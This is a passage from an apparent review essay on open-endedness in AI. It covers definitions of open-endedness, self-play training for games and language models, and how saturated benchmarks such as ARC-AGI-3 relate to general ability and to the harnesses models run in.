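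A more serious objection is that developers retrain models on new data, some of it from the models' own conversations, so the collection is not really fixed. Hughes and colleagues accept this and see such retraining as a possible route to open-endedness. But the open-ended system would then be the models, users and developers together, and much of the novelty might come from the people.

A more far-reaching objection is that a model's output depends on its context, the text available to it when it responds, as well as its weights. Hughes and colleagues concede that this "breaks the logic" of their argument. With some outside check on validity, a model could in principle keep recombining ideas in its context indefinitely.

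The coin example shows why the concession matters. The running total follows a fixed rule, since each flip adds or subtracts one, but it still passes the tests of novelty and learnability because each number depends on the one before. The noisy screen fails the novelty test because its frames are independent of one another. A model that answers unrelated requests resembles the noisy screen, while an agent that reads its own notes and earlier results before its next step is more like the running total. Fixed weights alone therefore do not prevent such an agent from being open-ended.

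*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) makes a similar point to the original argument about current agents. It concludes that they explore by chance and not out of curiosity, because they still sample their responses from a fixed distribution determined by their weights and conditioned on their context. That may be right about curiosity, but it does not follow that a long-running agent can't be open-ended, because its context keeps changing.

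Since 2024, models have also begun to learn much more from their own attempts through reinforcement learning, though mostly on tasks that people wrote. Agents now have much better outside checks too, such as the proof checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was in nobody's training data. An observer with unlimited computing power could have derived that proof from the axioms, but would find no theorem surprising. For human observers, the argument about fixed data does not rule out open-endedness in an agent with memory and a verifier. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places agents with added memory, and agents that modify themselves, between static models and fully open-ended systems.

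Agents that can produce novelty in principle don't necessarily do so in practice. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes an attempt to recreate Picbreeder, a website where people worked together to breed pictures, using AI agents that could see images. In preliminary experiments, the agents tended to publish one minor variation after another of a picture they already liked, even when the researchers warned them against it and gave them their whole session as context. The paper suggests that further training on past sessions might give the agents something like long-term memory.

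It can also be hard to tell whether what an agent produces is new. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses simulations in which agents settle on a shared norm. The norm may have emerged from their interactions, or they may have retrieved it from their training data. An observer who does not know the training data could find it equally surprising either way.

### Rival definitions

An older approach looks at how a system works. As Hughes and colleagues summarise it, Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four necessary conditions for open-ended evolution in 2014:

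1. Individuals must meet some minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
2. Evolution must create new opportunities to meet it.
3. Individuals must make their own decisions about how to interact with the world.
4. The way the system represents individuals must not limit how complex they can become.

The conditions can help explain why a system stalls. The original POET stalled because five features limited how complex its courses could become, which is much like failing the fourth condition. But the conditions apply only to evolution, and a system could meet all four and still not be open-ended.

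*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) sets a much weaker requirement, under which a process is open-ended if, at any time, it will still go on to produce something the observer will regard as new. Counting meets this requirement if the observer is naive enough to regard every number as new. It would fail the test of Hughes and colleagues once the observer knew the rule, because the observer would then predict every later number with zero loss.

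Sigaud and colleagues were aware of such trivial cases and suggested two remedies, a more demanding observer and a process that generates new kinds of goals as well as new goals. For example, a bus planner that tries different combinations of stops keeps to one kind of goal, but it would introduce another if it began deciding where to send nurses. The researchers admit that new kinds of goals can be trivial too.

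They also distinguish agents by whether their goals come from the environment or from the agent itself. People may influence an agent that generates its own goals. Hughes and colleagues leave this distinction out of their definition, although it matters a great deal for goal setting. But an agent that chooses all its own goals may still not be open-ended, because it may keep choosing from the same small set.

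Open-endedness is hard to test, partly because nobody can watch a process forever. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) accepts that no system is absolutely open-ended. *TerraLingua* (2026) points out that most definitions require researchers to decide in advance which things and which dimensions to examine, although an open-ended system may produce novelty along dimensions that nobody foresaw. A loss that the observer fixes beforehand can therefore miss novelty. For example, a loss that measures only the shape of the ground would not detect a new way of walking.

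*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) gives the most recent of these definitions. Zhu and Van Roy object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without acquiring any information that improves its performance, so they measure how much information an agent needs to reach a given level of reward. They work with bandits, simple problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward without altering the environment.

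Let θ stand for the hidden facts that determine the rewards. The bit-equivalent of an average reward ρ is

B(ρ) = the smallest possible I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing an action A whose expected reward is at least ρ.

Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information between θ and A, which measures how much the choice of action reflects the hidden facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose average bit-equivalent over the first T steps grows at least in proportion to T.

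Most standard bandits fail this test. Choosing the best of eight actions never takes more than three bits of information, however long the agent runs. With infinitely many actions whose average rewards are independent of one another, the average bit-equivalent can grow no faster than the logarithm of T, which allows about 10 bits after a thousand steps and 20 after a million.

Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment that passes the test. It is an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value. The values follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward is the sum of the values of the switches that are on, plus some noise. Turning on an unknown switch lowers the reward by one point on average, but about 16 per cent of the switches have positive values. An agent that knows the values of 12 switches, and turns on only the positive ones, can expect about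 one point per step. With 120 it can expect about ten. Because the row is endless, the agent can always increase its expected reward by learning the values of more switches.

Thompson sampling, a standard method that acts on a random but plausible guess about the hidden values, fails here because it would turn on infinitely many switches. An agent that considers only the first M switches can never use more than M bits. An agent can succeed by starting with a few switches and gradually considering more, but its designer has to provide the schedule.

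This definition does not apply to the running total of coin tosses, because the total involves no actions or rewards. So far the definition covers only bandits, and Zhu and Van Roy leave environments that change to future work. The environment also supplies the rewards, so the agent never has to decide what counts as doing better.

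## What self-play shows and what it leaves fixed

Self-play is training in which a system generates its own opponents or exercises by interacting with copies of itself, so people don't have to supply them. Of the established kinds of training, it should be the most likely to let a system set its own problems.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, learned Go entirely from games against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, turned its design into a more general program, AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Training repeats three steps:

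1. A neural network takes a position s and outputs a probability for each move, written together as p, and a value v. The value estimates the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The weights start out random, so the first estimates are worthless.
2. A tree search improves on these estimates by simulating many continuations. It favours moves that it has rarely tried, that have a high probability in p and that have led to positions with high values. The number of times it visits each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. AlphaZero uses π to choose the moves for both sides.
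3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result z, which is −1, 0 or 1. The training program then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss.

The loss is

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the value gets closer to the actual result, and the second shrinks as the network's move probabilities get closer to those from the search. The third term discourages large weights, and c controls how strongly it does so.

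Suppose a position has three legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and gives the position a value of 0.2. The search then gives the moves probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the player goes on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and the second is 1.23. If the network had matched the search, the second term would have been 0.80, the lowest possible for these search results. Training therefore raises the network's probability for the second move and its value estimate for the position. The next search starts from better estimates, and since both sides use the same network, the opponent improves at the same rate.

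AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training on several thousand specialised chips. It lost none of their 100 match games. It also beat Elmo, a champion shogi program, losing eight games, and won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. During training, it rediscovered the twelve most popular human chess openings.

AlphaZero generated its own opponents, positions and strategies. People gave it the rules, the legal moves and the definition of a win. They also changed the criterion when they moved from Go to chess. AlphaGo Zero had estimated the probability of winning, on the assumption that every game ends in a win or a loss. Chess has draws, so Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero estimate the expected result instead. They used the same training method for each game but trained a separate network, and *Learning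 to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

Strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero show that self-play can also leave gaps in a skill. In the best-known one, the attacker lets the Go program build a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Such positions probably came up rarely in self-play, because a copy of the program with the same weakness would not have been able to exploit it. The success criterion did not cause the gap, since the attacker wins under the ordinary rules.

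### Absolute Zero

A language model has no rulebook for checking whether an answer is right. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) addressed this by using tasks about computer programs, because a code executor can check the answers by running the programs. A single model writes the tasks as the proposer and attempts them as the solver.

Each task is built from a program, an input and the output that the program produces. Suppose the program sorts a list of numbers and removes the smallest. If the input is [4, 1, 3], the output is [3, 4]. The proposer can make three kinds of task out of such material:

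- **Deduction.** The solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- **Abduction.** The solver sees the program and the output and finds an input that would produce it. Any such input counts, so [0, 4, 3] is as good as [4, 1, 3].
- **Induction.** The solver sees some inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that fits them. The executor also tests this program on examples that the solver has not seen.

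For the first two kinds, the proposer writes only the program and the input. The executor runs them and records the output, so the answer does not depend on the model's judgement. It rejects programs that crash, that use certain risky software packages or that give different outputs on two runs. The proposer also sees some of its earlier tasks and is told to write something different. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example at the start, a program that returns its input unchanged, and report that the model could have started without it.

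### How the proposer earns its reward

The solver's reward depends on whether its answer is correct. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer receives

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

A task that the solver always or never solves therefore earns nothing.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used a different formula. They trained the proposer and the solver as two separate copies of a model, and the proposer wrote mathematics questions. R-Zero has no code executor. The solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the proposer receives

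r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch.

| Share of successful answers | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

In R-Zero the share can't actually be 0, because at least one of the ten answers always matches the most common one.

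Zhao and colleagues describe the best-rewarded tasks as moderately difficult, but their formula gives the highest rewards to tasks that the solver almost always fails. A task solved once in eight attempts would receive a reward of 0.875. R-Zero gives the highest reward when half the solver's answers agree. Huang and colleagues justify this with a result that relates how much the solver can still learn to p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate. This value is largest when p is 0.5.

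The exact shape of the reward may not matter much. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) added a reward that peaks at 0.5 to Absolute Zero, and its final accuracy fell by 2 per cent. They concluded that R-Zero's gains must come mostly from other parts of the system.

### Scores against models trained on human tasks

Zhao and colleagues tested Absolute Zero mainly on versions of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models. The coding version with 7 billion weights improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics benchmarks. The best earlier model in the comparison scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 curated mathematics problems. The Absolute Zero model's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all its practice tasks were about code. Some models trained directly on mathematics scored higher in mathematics, averaging up to 45.8,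 but lower in coding.

Larger models gained more. The average rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights and by about 13 for one with 14 billion. The method worked less well on Meta's Llama 3.1, where it raised the average from 16.0 to 19.2. Training on human-curated tasks instead raised it to 20.5.

R-Zero also came close to matching the results of training on human tasks. With Qwen3-4B, a newer model with 4 billion weights, it raised the average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.9. Absolute Zero reached 46.4 in the same comparison, and training on a human-labelled dataset gave about 50.6.

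Huang and colleagues also ran a control in which the proposer was not trained. The solver trained on its questions still reached 45.0, so about a third of the gain came from practising on questions the original model could already write. With a model twice the size, the share was about two-thirds.

In both papers, "zero data" refers only to the self-play stage. The models had already learned from huge collections of text, including code and mathematics written by people. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, found traces of this earlier training in the questions that models write. They asked several models for 1,000 questions or requests each without giving any examples, and each model produced a markedly different mix. The most varied model they reported scored 12.0 on an estimate of how many distinct kinds of request a set contains. The score rose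 to 29.1 when the researchers used a varied set of existing instructions as examples.

### Whether self-play goes beyond the original model

A model that scores higher after self-play may have learned something new or become more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Chae, Alam and Rastogi tried to distinguish these possibilities using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

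Suppose one model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, while another always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. With one attempt at each problem, the second model scores 60 per cent and the first 10 per cent. With 50 attempts at each, the second still solves 60 per cent, but the first solves more than 99 per cent, because it can solve every problem but rarely does so on a given attempt.

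Chae and colleagues compared Absolute Zero's 3- and 7-billion-parameter models with the original models from which they were trained. The self-play models did better when given few attempts and the original models did better when given many, although the second difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that, at least in these small models, self-play mainly increased the chance of producing solutions the original models could already find.

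They also argue formally that self-play can't exceed the capacity of the original model. Training reinforces only answers that the model produces, so an answer with zero probability can never earn a reward. But a language model typically gives almost any string of text some tiny probability, so this rules out very little in principle. AlphaZero was bounded in the same sense by the random play it started from, yet it became superhuman. Random play could in principle have produced any sequence of legal moves, including far better games than people play.

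In practice, self-play is limited because some answers are so improbable that they never appear during training. It could still reach them gradually if each round of tasks made the next step more likely. Chae and colleagues found some movement in this direction, since the proposer in Absolute Zero wrote harder questions as training went on. But the model's outputs also became less varied, and this happened faster when the proposer was learning than when the researchers kept it fixed.

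### Why proposers stop writing useful tasks

The proposer can run out of useful tasks early. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, followed R-Zero through five rounds of training and found that nearly all the proposer's stagnation occurred between the first and second rounds. Its questions had become too easy. For the smaller of two models, the solver's average success on new questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86, and R-Zero discards any question with a success rate above 0.7. A measure of repeated wording hardly changed, so the proposer was writing much the same questions in different words.

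For the larger model, with 8 billion weights, five rounds of ordinary R-Zero raised the average mathematics score only from 38.9 to 39.4. Dineen and colleagues blocked a random quarter of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch to keep it from settling into fixed phrases, and the solver's score rose to 43.8. Blocking a quarter lowered the smaller model's score from 38.3 to 36.5, but blocking 15 per cent raised it to 39.3.

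To test whether the questions themselves were better, the researchers had another model verify the answers and then trained a fresh model on each set of questions. The model trained on the more varied questions scored 41.3, compared with 38.2 for the one trained on the ordinary questions.

Dineen and colleagues think proposers stagnate because language lacks the constraints of a game. A chess position that keeps defeating a good player must be difficult under the rules. But a solver may give conflicting answers to a mathematics question because the question is difficult, badly worded or unanswerable. R-Zero can't distinguish these cases because it relies on the solver's own answers.

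The most common answer also became less reliable as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge these answers and found that 79 per cent were correct after the first round but only 63 per cent after the third. The solver's mathematics score fell in the fourth round, but wrong answers were probably not the only cause. In a further test, the smallest model began to decline when about 71 per cent of the answers were correct, while a larger one kept improving until fewer than half were. The researchers suspect that training a model only on its own output also reduces variety or amplifies biases.

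*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether stability depends more on the reward or on which tasks enter the training set. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote short Python programs and learned to predict their output. In some runs, a gate admitted only programs that ran properly and gave the same output twice, while in others almost every program got in. The researchers also varied the reward, giving points either for matching the program's actual output or for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers.

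| Solver's reward | Accuracy with the gate | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the executor's output | 0.71 | below 0.01 |
| Agrees with its own other answers | 0.67 | below 0.01 |

The model scored about 0.14 before training. It improved with the gate, even when the reward didn't depend on the true answer, and collapsed without it, even when the executor checked its answers. The collapse happened because the proposer wrote programs whose output varied with things like the random order in which Python prints a set. When rewarded for agreement, the solver learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong.

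Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language in which every valid expression has exactly one answer. Without the gate, solvers checked by the executor no longer collapsed, but they improved little. Solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse. The language's clear rules prevented ambiguous tasks, but agreement was still a poor criterion.

The gate also had to be fairly strict. Accuracy on the Python task was 0.65 when it let through 20 per cent of the faulty programs, but 0.004 when it let through 40 per cent. Even with a perfect gate, the model improved more slowly after about 160 training steps, when it relied mostly on old tasks, and had stopped improving by about step 440. By then, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's tasks were valid and suitably difficult. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

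These experiments used small models, and much larger ones may write useful tasks for longer, since R-Zero's larger models declined later than its smaller ones. But the problem is common. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that collapse is the default outcome when either the filtering of tasks or the reward loses its connection to correct answers. Yu and colleagues found a similar plateau in a related method, in which a model trains repeatedly on its own answers. One model's score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 over three rounds, but further rounds helped little or made it worse.

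Yu and colleagues also found that most self-play research concentrates on subjects where a program can check the answers. To see what happens in other subjects, they tested whether AI judges could choose the better of two responses when the worse one had a misleading advantage, such as greater length. Most judges chose correctly about half the time or less without a written list of criteria, but their accuracy rose to between 64 and 84 per cent when they had one. So self-play may benefit from more explicit criteria even where no program can check the answers, although somebody or something has to write those criteria.

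### Methods that delay the plateau

Newer methods give the proposer more information about what the solver needs to practise. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, DiagEvo. Another language model compares a failed solution with one that reached the accepted answer and records where the reasoning first went wrong. For example, the solver may have used an inequality without checking when its two sides can be equal. The proposer then writes questions that target this mistake, along with others on subjects it chooses.

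With an 8-billion-parameter model, DiagEvo averaged 72.3 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.8 for R-Zero. Unlike systems that aim only for a level of difficulty, DiagEvo targets the solver's diagnosed weaknesses. But the diagnosis comes from an outside model whose weights stay fixed. DiagEvo also marks a weakness as mastered once the solver's answers to related questions mostly agree, so it could do so even when the solver makes the same mistake every time.

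Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, applied self-play to planning problems such as scheduling. Their system, OPT-Zero, writes a description of a practical situation, a mathematical version of the problem and code that solves it. Existing optimisation software then checks the result. The proposer's reward is a product of three scores:

R = validity × correctness × structure

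Validity is 1 if the software can find a best solution and 0 otherwise. Correctness is highest if the proposer's own code gives the same result. Structure rewards problems whose variables and constraints depend on one another, and OPT-Zero keeps adjusting its structure target to suit the solver's current ability. This worked better than a simple reward for valid problems.

This reward would not measure whether a problem has the right objective. In the bus example, OPT-Zero could write a problem in which the goal is to choose the stops that minimise lateness at the hospital. With enough stops and buses, the problem could earn a high score for structure, and the software would find the best answer. The reward would be just as high if that answer left ten people at the roadside, because validity means only that the stated problem has a best solution.

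### From writing tasks to setting goals

Self-play systems generate much more than answers, but people still provide the framework for their tasks.

| System | What it generates | What people provide |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Opponents, positions and strategies | Rules, legal moves and the meaning of winning |
| Absolute Zero | Programs, inputs and descriptions | Three kinds of task, the code executor and a reward for difficulty |
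| R-Zero | Mathematics questions and answers | The subject and level, the majority vote and a target of 50 per cent agreement |
| OPT-Zero | Planning problems with solutions | The class of problem, the checking software and a measure of structure |

The framework can include specific guidance. R-Zero's proposer is instructed to write a competition problem that fewer than 30 per cent of advanced high-school students could solve, and to avoid textbook clichés. Its instructions also list possible branches of mathematics. Some systems need less guidance. *LongZero* (2026) mentions one that generates its tasks from a single topic prompt, but a person still chooses the topic.

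One could argue that a proposer already sets goals in a small way, because it makes up its own tasks and learns to pick ones that suit the solver. This matches the account of problem formulation as a search for questions that score well on a measure of interest. Here the measure is the chance that the solver will fail in a useful way. A pianist who practises scales also chooses exercises for what they teach, and that choice still counts even though scales are not music.

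But problem formulation also requires a reason why the answer would matter. Suppose the proposer in Absolute Zero writes a program that pointlessly checks whether a sentence has a prime number of letters. The program runs safely and gives the same output each time. If the solver gets it right a quarter of the time, the proposer earns 0.75, as much as it would for a program that somebody needed. Absolute Zero has no step in which the system stops practising and chooses a problem because the answer matters.

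Learning to write tasks did not make the model better at solving them either. When Dineen and colleagues tested R-Zero's larger proposer on mathematics after five rounds, it scored 38.8, compared with 38.9 at the start. This is weak evidence against a simple form of Simon's view, in which formulating and solving problems draw on the same skill. It is weak because the proposer had learned only to produce questions of a certain difficulty, and may have done so with a few templates.

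Self-play also gives no direct evidence that AI systems cannot set goals. Researchers chose the fixed framework because it made progress measurable and training more stable. AlphaZero had no way to propose a different game, so its results can't show whether a system with that option would use it well. The plateaus are weak evidence of a general limit because they occurred in small models under particular rewards, and changes to the vocabulary or the choice of practice questions raised the scores.

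Chen, Wang and Qu describe a more serious difficulty for self-play, which they call frame lock-in. A system can notice some failures from its own records, such as repetitive questions, but if its questions are varied and its answers correct, it has no sign that the subject has stopped being worth pursuing. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish judging a proposed direction, which researchers can test, from noticing that a different direction is needed. They acknowledge that the evidence for frame lock-in is scattered. People also pursue outdated questions, but they can hear objections from colleagues or see that nobody uses their results. A self-play system could receive similar information if its designers allowed it.

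An experiment on goal setting would have to let the system change part of the framework. Absolute Zero excludes programs with random outputs because they are harder to check. Zhao and colleagues made that choice and suggested that future versions might include such programs. A system could instead identify the exclusion, explain what the solver was missing and propose a new check, such as running each program a thousand times and comparing how often each output appears. Researchers could then test whether the change improved performance on tasks that were not used to calculate the system's reward.

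## What a saturated benchmark shows

Like self-play systems, systems that take benchmarks work inside a framework that people built, because whoever writes a benchmark specifies every task in it. People still often cite high scores as evidence of general ability. High scores become a different kind of evidence at benchmark saturation, when the best systems score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

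In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on that score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which built the test, called the result a major milestone in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

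### From a top score to general ability

A top score on a benchmark shows general ability only if the tasks are a fair sample of that ability, the system did not earn its score by a shortcut, and the ability carries over to tasks that are not on the test.

The first premise depends on how the ability is defined. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and its designers aim for people to finish them in about 20 minutes. These limits stop specialist knowledge from deciding the result. They also exclude every skill that takes a person months to learn, so even a legitimate perfect score demonstrates only a small part of the ability ARC Prize defines.

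A program with no ability can violate the second premise. The foundation released one that scores 100 per cent on all the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying moves recorded from people. Partly for this reason, the foundation's official leaderboard counts only scores on private games.

The third premise can fail even within a single benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the test, describes a harness that researchers at Duke University developed on three public games. When the foundation tried the harness on other games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent in one game but stayed at 0 in another.

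### Practice that covers the test

The first ARC test, which François Chollet published in 2019, consists of small coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Each task has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the hidden tasks, and the best entry in 2024 solved 53.5 per cent.

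ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with rules that take several steps to work out. People needed about five minutes per task, up from 30 seconds on the earlier version. ARC Prize (2025) reported at the launch that plain language models scored 0 and that models trained to reason at length scored in single digits. The winning competition entry that year reached 24 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and by December the best verified commercial model had reached 37.6 per cent. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the competition's Grand Prize a year later with 91.25 per cent on hidden tasks.

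The foundation believes that commercial models improved partly through dense practice. A developer can have a model write new puzzles in the style of the test, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat this for millions of puzzles. This is close to the proposer and solver of self-play, except that the puzzles imitate a test someone else designed.

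Suppose every puzzle combines three rules from a set of 40. There are 9,880 such combinations, so a million practice puzzles would cover each one about a hundred times. A hidden test puzzle would have a new grid, but the model would already have practised that combination of rules, so it would have little left to work out.

The foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received ARC puzzles as grids of digits. The instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those digits. The model had evidently learned from a good deal of ARC material. It is unclear how much practice contributed to its score, since the model could have picked up the colours from puzzles and discussions that have been public for years.

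Whether such practice is a shortcut depends on what the score was meant to measure. A model trained on a million puzzles really can solve puzzles of that kind. But Chollet designed the test to measure how well a system copes with something new. After such practice the puzzles are no longer new to the model, so its score is not a good measure of that ability.

Tests of software repair have had related problems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct repairs. The two faults make each other worse. Suppose that one task in ten accepts only the original programmer's repair. A skilled programmer new to the project would score about 90 per cent. A model that remembered the original repairs could score 100, so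 differences near the top of the scale would reflect memory.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

With ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tried to counter dense practice. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and can also undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. A level ends when the player reaches a winning state that the designer programmed. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

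There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models and half are for the competition. They are harder than the public games and mostly work differently. The designers checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined.

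Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore does not mean that a typical person can solve them all.

The score measures how few actions a system needs. For each level,

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is roughly the median for the people who finished the level. If people needed 10 actions and the system needed 20, the system gets 25 per cent for that level. Thinking, however long it takes, doesn't count as an action.

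Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. A system that matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as they do on the fourth and fails the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47 per cent. A cap stops very efficient play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones.

At the launch in March 2026, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. If all 55 games in that set had five levels, this would equal finishing the first level of about four games at human pace and nothing else. The models hardly finished any levels. Wasted moves alone can't explain such low scores, because official runs stop at five times the human number of actions and any level finished within that limit earns at least 4 per cent.

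ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported no improvement in the spring. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) and The Decoder both reported improvement beginning in the summer. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results as of early December.

| System (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|
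| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.78% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

With OpenAI's settings, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that the model turned each game into compact rules and tracked them in a shorthand it had made up, in which a line such as "extend8 to3" stood for a planned move.

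People still chose how to measure efficiency. If the foundation had measured it in money, the human testers would have been far ahead. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed.

### Goal setting or goal inference

*ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting among the four abilities its games test and says an agent must choose what to aim for from "its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". In a later announcement, ARC Prize wrote that the games reward the ability "to set your own goals" when the objective isn't clear. *ARC-AGI-3* also calls this ability goal inference, which better describes what the games are designed to test.

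Suppose a player discovers that pressing a key makes coloured blocks slide, and decides to arrange them in a symmetrical pattern. This might be interesting and done well, but the score will be zero unless the designer happened to make symmetry the winning state. The player's task is to discover a goal that somebody else has already chosen.

The designers also made sure that players could find the goal. When too few testers completed a game, the foundation studied recordings to see where they got stuck and sent the game back for changes. Even the official instructions to the model include the general goal ("You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."), though they don't specify what counts as winning.

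Methods that do well on the games treat the goal as a hidden fact. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system that writes its current guess about the goal as a yes-or-no condition in a program. The system then plans and follows a route to a state that meets the condition. If nothing happens there, the guess was wrong and the system revises it. It also models how the game works and seeks out the effects it understands least. The system raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on the public games from 1.5 to 78.4 per cent. Goal inference alone does not explain all of that gain, since removing one of the exploration components lowered the score by about 20 points.

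A defender of the foundation's wording could correctly point out that before its first win, an agent has to guess from the look of the screen alone which states are worth reaching, and that this takes more initiative than following an instruction. But the agent should drop a guess as soon as the game shows it to be wrong, however interesting it was. ARC Prize acknowledged in September that the games have "closed-ended mechanics and goals".

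The result is still an advance, because people no longer have to spell out the rules or what counts as winning.

### The contribution of the harness

Both scores came from the same model, GPT-6 Astra, so the 37-point difference must come from the harness and settings. With the standard harness, the model writes notes and decides which to carry forward. OpenAI's settings also preserve its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories.

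Memory seems to account for most of the gap. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. With OpenAI's settings, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every reasoning level.

A low score can therefore mislead as much as a high one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning and so remember why it had made each move.

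ARC Prize thinks that a truly general system should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and it now reports results for both that harness and the providers' own settings. By December the best models all scored between 97.5 and 100 per cent with the providers' settings, too close to tell them apart. With the standard harness, their scores still ranged from 49.8 to 81.2 per cent. So whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated depends on the harness.

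Competitors with smaller budgets also built elaborate harnesses. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran an open model without internet access on limited hardware. Each agent tried a few actions at a time and saved the rules it had confirmed or rejected to files it could consult later. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many separate design and training choices. People made those choices, so part of the score reflects their understanding of how to explore an unfamiliar game.

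### FrontierMath and the supply of answered questions

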